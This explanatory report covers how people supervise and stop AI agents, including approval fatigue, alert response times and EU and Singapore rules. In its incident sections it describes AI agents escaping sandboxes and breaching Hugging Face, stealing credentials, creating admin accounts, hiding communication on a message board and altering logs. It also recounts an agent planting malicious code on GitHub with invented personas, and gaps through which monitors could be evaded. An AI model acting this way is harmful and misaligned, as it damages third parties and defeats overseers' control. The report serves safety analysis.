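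Reviewing only the 101 alerts that the automatic check would raise each day reduces the work to a little more than one full shift. But the check in that example misses one harmful call in ten, and the employee never sees those calls. An employee who sees only alerts also can't tell how many harmful calls the check misses, and gradually becomes less familiar with ordinary refunds. About 99% of the alerts are false, so the employee comes to expect that the next one will be false too. Each alert concerns a single call, so a customer who collects a small refund every week may never stand out.

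The same employee would be more useful reviewing a random sample of 50 cases and the three alerts left after the second check. This would take about four and a half hours. The sample keeps the employee familiar with ordinary work and gives the shop some chance of finding a common error that both checks miss.

### What people approve in Claude Code

The largest published dataset on how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code, which originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026, the company put the figure at 97%. It calls the result "approval fatigue", meaning that people who face many requests in a row stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone doesn't establish that users stopped paying attention, because most of the commands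 were probably safe. A better clue is that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A plan requires one decision about what the agent should do, while a long task may bring dozens of requests to approve individual commands.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent). Anthropic sees a shift from approving actions to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as slight. Experienced users interrupted nearly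 twice as often, but they still let about 91% of turns run to the end, and they may have given Claude harder tasks that needed more correction.

The interruption rate is better evidence that users steer the agent than that they prevent it from doing harm. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons.

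Some oversight comes from the agent pausing to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps when an instruction is vague, but a refund agent that mistakes a forged note for a real one has no reason to ask. Among customers who connect their own software to Claude, the share of tool calls with some human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

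To measure whether people notice danger, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work in a test environment. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 30 seconds per request, an employee at the shop would reach 50 requests in 25 minutes.

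In this test, the classifier caught all but six of the 143 dangerous commands that testers refused. Adding these tired reviewers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943.

The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and the code wasn't their own, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose database is at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with automatic checks as the default. It also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. This comparison is even weaker evidence, because people chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded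 the harm.

Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests lead to unsafe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still lets 11% of dangerous commands through. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic wrote then that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression". In its August announcement, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

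### A shorter day with fewer decisions

People did much better in an experiment with only 18 decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the person had asked for.

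| How permission worked | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model decides which actions to ask about | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. Setting the rules seems to have made them more lenient, although Yan treats this comparison as exploratory. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so an operator can't judge an arrangement by how much control its users feel they have.

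In Yan's experiment, participants who had to review every action spent about eight seconds on each decision and still blocked more than half of the unrequested actions. They read plain descriptions of what each action would do, and nearly two in five of the actions were unrequested. Testers in Anthropic's experiment saw one dangerous command among many ordinary requests. Neither experiment separates the effect of clear wording from that of how often a request is wrong, and Yan's was a simulation with no real money at stake.

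*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a person can make an agent less safe, because each request leaves the reviewer less attention for the next. The two experiments give a rough estimate of the effect on the shop. If its employees review every call and recognise 13.6% of the harmful ones, they stop about 14% of them. If they review only the alerts left after both automatic checks, which together catch 81% of harmful calls, and recognise 60% of the harmful calls among them, they stop about 49%, more than three times as many, with far fewer staff. A reviewer facing all 101 alerts from the first check might recognise less than 60%, since the testers' attention had already collapsed after 50 requests.

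### Automation bias and loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine parts of a job and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But someone who seldom does the job by hand loses the skill needed to take over. Operators get the least practice with the most reliable machines, so those machines may need the most investment in operator training. Bainbridge also noted that even a motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

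Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found that people check an automated system too little when other tasks compete for their attention, a problem known as complacency. Automation bias, the tendency to give a system's advice too much weight, leads people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert. An employee might approve the €180 refund because the agent proposed it, or overlook an odd refund because no monitor flagged it. Both experts and beginners were susceptible, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

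Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this research to agents. They argue that approvals become routine because users have to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while the agent produces plans, reasoning and tool results faster than anyone can read them. They also argue that users get less practice at the task, and so become worse at judging whether the agent has done it well.

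Mitchell and her co-authors also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent. Developers often train models on people's reactions or use those reactions to measure success. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, the approval counts in favour of confident, easily skimmed plans, which makes the next review harder.

The strongest direct evidence about agents concerns reviewers' short-term lapses of attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Dissanayake and her team observed something similar in an experiment with 36 people, in which the agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed visibly, and sometimes code with an error that passed the available checks. Participants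 usually noticed the visible failures but often missed the errors that passed the checks, even when they were highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the error, and others misread evidence of it.

There is less direct evidence that using agents erodes skill over months or years. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues that their programming skills were "getting rusty". The research that Mitchell and colleagues cite on critical thinking and brain activity concerns AI assistance more broadly, and includes a study of people writing essays with a language model. The work on operators who lose track of an automated system comes from aviation and other older forms of automation. These results make a decline in skill plausible for people who supervise agents, but they can't show how fast it happens or whether an employee who still handles some refunds by hand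 would avoid it.

The paper's remedies cover both the software and the workplace. At the shop, they might look like this:

- The employee decides on a refund before seeing what the agent proposes, so that the proposal can't influence the decision.
- The employee reviews related actions together, such as the lookup, the payment and the email for one order.
- A manager plants known errors and gives the employee a break or more training after a miss.
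- The employee handles some refunds each week without the agent, and staff take turns at reviewing.
- The shop doesn't reward reviewers for the number of refunds they approve.

Mitchell and her co-authors drew these measures from several fields and proposed some themselves. They did not test the combination on people supervising agents. They acknowledge that planting errors and recording decision times amount to surveillance of employees, and a manager could misuse the data to judge someone's general performance.

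Some people expect users to learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives the user a page to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a plan with many steps. Others expect better explanations to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help, but note that explanations may be wrong and that people seldom examine them closely.

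### Reviewers who start from the agent's explanation

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind the Oxford and SaferAI warning about agents' accounts of their own code. They modelled a generic AI company using a safety-engineering method that looks for harm arising when every part of a system works normally. In their model, the reviewer reads the agent's account and then checks whether the code matches it, but whether the agent should have written that code at all may matter more. They argue that this affects careful reviewers too.

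The analysis also describes how review can weaken over months. Staff add exceptions to permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while the agents submit more code to the same number of reviewers. Each decision seems reasonable but reduces the margin for error.

Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help suggest these patterns and haven't confirmed that they occur in practice. Claude Code's classifier provides some related evidence. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. When Anthropic put them back, along with the results of tool calls, the classifier did worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's instructions. The classifier is a model, though, and people may respond differently.

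Many people don't read an agent's reasoning. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped it because it took too much time or contained too much information. One said that following it closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

### What people add

An employee can know things that are not in the agent's trace. If a courier dropped a pallet of kettles on Tuesday, ten similar complaints on Thursday are probably honest, though a monitor may flag them as fraud. A manager also has authority that a model lacks unless the shop delegates it. When a loyal customer asks for a refund two days after the deadline, the manager can make an exception without guessing whether someone else would permit it. Someone at the shop also has to judge whether applying a rule serves its purpose, because refusing a doubtful €38 claim may follow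 the rules and still be a bad way to treat a customer of ten years.

The errors of Claude Code's classifier support this case. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asked Claude to "clean up the PR" had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant and can settle the question in seconds if they are paying attention when the request reaches them. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people use this knowledge when the decision is about purpose.

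Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, raises a more serious objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and he argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies require. He says the requirement also does harm, because it makes a faulty or controversial system seem acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility. Green wasn't writing about agents, but the refund agent could raise the same problem. A promise that "a person checks every refund" might persuade the shop's owner to give the agent a payment tool it shouldn't have.

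Green would still allow human review, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt the system. A shop doesn't need a public review, but it can test its reviewers before relying on them. It could add 20 wrong refunds to a month's cases and set the payment tool never to pay them. If the employee approves 15, the shop should lower the limit on what the agent can pay, or send the employee fewer cases and test again.

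## Stopping an agent in time

An employee who spots a wrong refund still has to stop it before the money is out of reach. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors as a way to stop an agent before it can cause harm. Whether they succeed depends on how long the response takes. Detection lasts from the harmful action to the alert. Triage lasts from the alert until a person decides that the problem is real. Containment lasts from that decision until the agent can do no further harm. All this has to happen before the harm becomes irreversible:

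detection + triage + containment < time until the harm is irreversible

### A 50-minute response

Suppose the shop's monitor takes 15 minutes to flag a wrong action, an employee takes 20 minutes to check the alert, and suspending the agent and calling the payment company takes another 15. The table applies this response to two invented accidents. The refund agent pays the wrong person in the first, and an agent that tidies up old records deletes the whole order database in the second.

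| | Wrong payment | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Triage | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Containment | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total response | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Harm becomes irreversible after | 2 hours | 4 seconds |

The shop can recall a payment for two hours, so it gets the money back with 70 minutes to spare. The database is deleted long before anyone sees the alert, and even a response ten times faster would take five minutes. Only a check that runs before the deletion can prevent it.

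The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that people may in theory be able to criticise a machine's actions, but are so slow that their criticism may come far too late to matter. He compared them to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit a wall.

The shop can also give itself more time to respond. It could hold each refund for an hour before sending it, keep outgoing emails for ten minutes, and move deleted records to a bin that empties after 30 days. A 50-minute response would then be fast enough to stop a refund or recover deleted records, but not to stop an email. Customers would wait longer for their refunds, though. A nightly backup also helps, but if the agent deletes the database at three in the afternoon, the shop loses 15 hours of orders.

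The calculation also assumes that someone is at work. If the shop's only reviewer works from 9:00 to 17:00, an alert at 23:00 waits ten hours. The shop can recall a payment in time only if the agent makes it between 7:35 and 16:10. If wrong payments are spread evenly over the day, about 36% of them fall in that window. An average response time for alerts handled during the day would not show this.

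If the same trick keeps working, the shop may have about 87 payments to recall after 50 minutes instead of one.

### What each way of stopping leaves undone

An operator can take several steps once it knows something is wrong, and usually needs more than one.

| Step | What it does | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | The agent makes no new tool calls | Calls already sent go through, and programs the agent started may keep running |
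| Revoke credentials | The agent's own passwords and keys stop working | Credentials that belong to others still work, and open sessions may too |
| Cut network access | The agent can't reach other systems | It can still damage the machine it runs on, and data that has left is gone |
| Roll back changes | Files, databases and settings return to an earlier state | Emails stay sent, and honest changes made since the backup disappear |
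| Warn third parties | They can block the agent, change passwords and check their own records | They may already have suffered the harm |

Pausing is the easiest step to reverse, so it suits moments when an employee is still unsure. The shop should pause only the case in question where it can, because that delays only one customer. If it stopped the whole agent for five minutes at each of the 101 daily alerts from its first automatic check, customers would go without refunds for more than eight hours a day.

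The order of the recovery steps matters as well. If the shop restores its database before it revokes the agent's login, the agent can delete the database again. If the shop wipes a computer before copying its records, it may never learn what the agent did there. Some rollbacks are new transactions. For example, once the recall period for a refund has passed, the shop has to ask the customer to pay the money back, and the customer can refuse.

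### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives a detailed timeline in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs gain internet access that OpenAI did not intend; an internal team notices some of this at around the same time |
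| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over a shared software store, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first confidential data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face ends |
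| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's security tool raises an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |

The first of the four conditions for control was met. OpenAI had enough records to reconstruct much of the incident to the minute. It says the agents' observed attempts to alter the record of their tool use did not affect the logs its monitors read.

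The third condition, that somebody with the power to stop the agent acts in time, was not met on 27 June. The staff who investigated that day found that agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route to other systems, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. Their advice is easier to understand given that the run was a hacking test, which is partly supposed to produce suspicious network activity. But the alert came two weeks before the first data left Hugging Face, so the staff had plenty of time to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

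OpenAI stopped the agents on 5 July for a little over two days. It revoked their credentials, rebuilt the software store and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important the message board was, so the tests resumed with agents that could find another way out.

The second condition, recognition, was not met after 8 July. OpenAI was not running its misbehaviour monitors on these tests, and more than eight days passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's data and the alert on 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had discovered the break-in on its own. The agents had run their own code on 41 of its production workers (programs that process datasets) and had downloaded four private code repositories.

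Even after the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. During that time, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. Staff did not know at first that the alert was related to Hugging Face, but the delay let a second incident grow inside OpenAI's own systems.

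Stopping the agents completely took another ten days. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down 311 repositories used for messages. They then blocked the test and, at first, cut off all outbound network access from the research environment. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the family of models responsible for most of the break-in. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version.

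Revoking credentials may achieve little if agents have left other material behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found what earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access.

OpenAI had only partial control over the fourth condition, limiting or undoing the damage. It could reset its own passwords but not Hugging Face's, which only Hugging Face could change. By the time OpenAI called on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials. A warning a week earlier would have been far more useful, but OpenAI did not yet know of any problem.

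### The AI Security Institute's own test

The UK AI Security Institute took much less time to stop its agents once it had an alert. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on the code-sharing platform GitHub, and invented people who urged the project's maintainer to accept it.

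The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

For up to three days before that, no one had recognized what was happening. AISI had records of the runs, but no monitor built to watch the test as it happened. The alert came from general monitoring of network traffic, so an agent that had sent nothing unusual over the network might have gone on for longer. AISI says it is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test.

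People outside AISI limited the damage. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and to notify the people it had contacted, but it couldn't take back messages they had already read.

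On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a second investigation, into why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. The results show why an operator shouldn't rely on telling an agent to stop or explaining that something is wrong. In simulated versions of the test, the researchers repeatedly edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

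Mythos 5 also often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. This can slow triage, because an employee who reads "the target is simulated" may close the alert. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

When Anthropic reran the incident from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the reruns, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The 83% applies to an agent that had already failed at its task and reached that point, so it is weak evidence of how often a fresh run would end in an attack.

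The tasks contributed to both this incident and the one at OpenAI. Some of AISI's instructions contained errors that led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, though agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they worked.

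Limiting how long an agent can keep trying would therefore remove some of the opportunity for harm, even if nobody notices anything wrong. The refund agent normally finishes a case in four calls, so the shop could end any run at 20 and pass the case to an employee. OpenAI had a reason not to set such a limit, because it wanted to measure the most its models could achieve, but a shop doesn't need to measure that.

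### The September incident and the replay

OpenAI's response was much faster on 20 September, when a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. This is known as the DNS incident, after the system that matches website names to internet addresses. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today notes that the training run was still under way. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and had disclosed the incident by 25 September. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

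The first three conditions held in this case. The fourth held only partly, because the agent had already sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI could stop further queries but couldn't recall that one. The 18 minutes cover detection and the start of triage, but not the time needed to decide what to do and end the run.

Eighteen minutes would have been far too slow to stop some of what happened at Hugging Face. On 11 July, the first confidential data leaked three minutes after the agents' last preparation, and 26 minutes later, stolen credentials were on the agents' message board. An alert triggered by the leak would have started the response after the harm was done. To stop the break-in, OpenAI needed an alert when the agents left their sandbox.

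OpenAI tested whether its new monitors would have warned staff in time by replaying the recorded activity through them. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. If staff had then taken as long to begin stopping the tests as they did on 19 July, they would still have begun about a day before the breach. The replay is good evidence that the records contained enough information for a monitor to detect the danger in time.

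The reconstruction is weaker evidence of what would have happened in July. OpenAI carried it out itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The company had also become better at finding this kind of behaviour by studying the incident. Agents in a recording also can't react to being watched or interrupted.

The published 30-minute margin also depends on which event counts as the escape. It fits an escape on 9 July, but according to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached an outside website just after midnight on 8 July.

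The replay ends with an alert, as the monitoring did on 27 June, when staff let the run continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules. Teams that receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In October, OpenAI was still working on a mechanism to pause the activity automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

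False alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping alerts active around the clock for everything it monitors. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at any hour. Alerts from other traffic go out during office hours, and those from internal Codex use are switched off. The Hugging Face incident arose in evaluations, so under these rules the alert might not have gone out until morning. The agents escaped on a Thursday, so staff in California would have had most of Friday to act. If they had escaped a day later, the alert might not have gone out until Monday, after the breach.

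The September case is better evidence because the monitors worked in live use, on an incident that OpenAI had not arranged. But it is a single case, and it happened in training, where staffing is best. An earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring also had a serious delay. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks in July and August looking for weaknesses in the version used until 21 July. Diario TI reports that this version reviewed an agent only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone its review indefinitely. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

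A check before each risky call avoids the problem of response time. In Codex, OpenAI offers an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines any call that needs special permission before it runs. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. These are also the company's own results, and a dangerous action could still have gone through.

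OpenAI also monitors for hacking when some customers use its most capable models with tools. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own systems. OpenAI's staff don't routinely review these cases, so customers need someone to read the alerts, and a business with nobody on duty at night benefits more from the pause.

### The Medicare website and Meta's data

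Some failures involve much simpler events. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looked for another way into an Australian Medicare website after being refused access. The case led Arora to call a new attempt after a refusal a red flag. Either no monitor recognised the refusal as a warning, or nobody acted on it before the agent tried again, so the second or third condition failed.

A refusal is an unusually good moment to stop an agent. It comes before the agent has gained entry, and under the shop's rule that a refusal ends the run, detection, triage and containment together take less than a second. If the website's refusal looks like an ordinary error, the rule can trigger only after repeated attempts by different routes, which takes longer and causes more false alarms.

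The two-hour data exposure at Meta in March 2026, which Srikumar and Nguyen mention, is closer to what might happen in an ordinary business. The second condition was not met until someone noticed the exposure. With the same delay, a shop that had two hours to recall a payment would have just missed the deadline. Exposed data can cause harm much sooner, because the first unauthorised person to open a file may copy it at once.

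Closing access afterwards prevents further reading but doesn't erase what people remember or have saved. The operator can at least check the access logs for who opened the files and ask them to delete any copies. If nobody opened them, the two hours did little harm. A tool that refuses to share sensitive files outside an approved group would make the operator's response time much less important.

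### Why these cases give no detection rate

Counting the cases that monitors caught and those they are known to have missed doesn't give a detection rate. As with OpenAI's alert counts, nobody knows how many harmful actions there were in total, because the ones nobody notices aren't reported. If the shop discovers eight wrong refunds in a month, there may have been ten in total or 800.

Operators who investigate only the run that first draws their attention can miss unauthorised actions in others. In the AISI incident, the team's initial review uncovered the malicious code from one run. A later search of all 122 runs, partly automated and partly by hand, found unauthorised actions in ten.

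The published cases are also unrepresentative. Most of the detailed reports concern hacking tests, where developers had switched off some safeguards and researchers had reason to examine the transcripts. A business that finds a wrong payment in its accounts may correct it without telling anyone. Hugging Face made its case public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved, but a victim that hadn't noticed the problem could not have reported it.

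Searching old records can find some of the missing cases. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations. Anthropic searched its own transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Claude found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

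Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the search has high recall. A search that finds only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like. The first search would miss harm that left no sign of internet access.

Some activity may never reach a monitor. METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's earlier system may have missed about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have reviewed between May and July. Even a monitor that detected every harmful action in the traffic it reviewed would miss any in the unreviewed traffic.

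An operator does know how many harmful actions there are when it plants them itself, as the shop does with wrong refunds to test its reviewers. OpenAI could calculate a detection rate from its simulated attacks in the same way, but its October description gives none. Operators can also use planted actions to measure response time. The shop could plant a wrong refund at 23:00 on a Saturday and record when the alert arrives, when somebody opens it and when the agent loses access to the payment tool. If the response takes until Monday morning, a two-hour recall period offers no protection at weekends.

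## Who must monitor an agent and who answers for it

Duties to monitor an agent depend mostly on the agent's purpose. A shop whose agent issues refunds for kettles is using it for a low-risk purpose, so leaving Saturday night's alerts until Monday morning is a poor safeguard but probably doesn't break any law on AI. The rules on who pays for harm apply much more widely, so the shop may still have to pay for what its agent does even if it had no duty to monitor it.

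### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 has no separate category for agents. Its main monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a label that depends on what a system is for. Annex III lists high-risk purposes, including selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, marking exams and deciding on public benefits. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, is also high-risk. A system with a listed purpose can be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people.

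The annex doesn't cover refunds on household goods, so the refund agent isn't high-risk. It would be high-risk if the shop also let it decide which customers may pay in instalments, because that means assessing their creditworthiness. The table applies four articles of the Act to an agent that makes such decisions. The "provider" is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. The "deployer" is the company that uses the system, so the deployer is the operator.

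| Article | Who has the duty | Duty | The instalment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system to log events automatically throughout its life | The agent logs each application and decision |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | An employee can overturn a refusal or halt the agent |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint overseers with the skill and authority to act; monitor the system; keep the logs it controls for at least six months; suspend use and notify others if it finds a risk | The shop trains an employee, keeps the logs and stops the agent if it turns away the wrong people |
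| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale | The provider gathers reports of wrong refusals from all its customers |

A company that builds its own agent on a rented model can be both provider and deployer. It can also become a provider without meaning to, because it takes on the provider's duties if it gives an existing system a high-risk purpose. The gradual growth in permissions that Arora describes could therefore change the company's legal position without anyone there noticing.

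These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used for the purposes in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Once they apply, a company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

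Even then, a company could keep good records and still have little control. Article 12 doesn't list the fields that most logs must contain, so a log might leave out the permissions that applied to an action. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to reverse the system's output, which is possible for a refused credit application but not for an email the customer has read. Neither article expressly requires a check before each action. But oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could decide that reviewing an agent's payments a day after they were made was inadequate.

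Two other duties in the Act matter to the shop, though neither requires anyone to check whether a refund was right. People who deal directly with an AI system must be told so, unless it is obvious. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.

### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's launch statement of 22 January, calls on companies to limit the risks in advance, make people accountable, build technical controls and inform the agent's users. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

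*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the current version of the framework from Singapore's media and technology authority, IMDA, is more specific than the EU Act about what should follow an alert. Low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while a high-priority one may require halting the agent until a person has assessed it. If the people who approve actions are unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default. At the shop, an alert at 23:00 on Saturday would therefore delay a refund. IMDA also recommends that nobody be able to give an agent more authority than they have, and that companies keep records of failures that nobody can delete.

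In one of its case studies, GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, gave coding agents to its own employees in October 2025 but didn't let the agents connect to any MCP servers and kept them away from critical systems. It built central logging and monitoring while those limits were in place, and only then began extending the agents to other agencies. This order was sensible because the limits kept possible damage small while monitoring was weakest.

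The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is the central bank and financial regulator, published a stricter design with banks and technology companies on 3 July 2026. It is called SAFR, for "Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime", and it puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and the resulting action. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* describes its four parts. Here is how they might handle the €180 refund on a €38 order:

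1. The agent states what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. An identity check then confirms that the request comes from the registered refund agent.
2. A repository of controls supplies the rules that apply, including the rule that refunds may not exceed the price of the order.
3. A "disposition engine" compares the request with the rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. Here it denies the payment or passes it to an employee.
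4. An audit log records the decision in a form that reveals later tampering.

SAFR would stop this payment before any money left and show afterwards which rule had applied. But its rules can fall behind the agent. Wei You Pan observes in The Business Times that agents act at machine speed while people still change the policies governing them at human speed. When he asked an executive at an international bank whether an agent's permissions could adjust immediately to new circumstances, the executive said the question needed more analysis.

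SAFR isn't binding either. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it neither constitutes nor anticipates regulatory guidance or supervisory expectations. Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier MAS frameworks began as voluntary guidance and later shaped its supervision. That is a forecast by lawyers, but the earlier frameworks make it reasonable.

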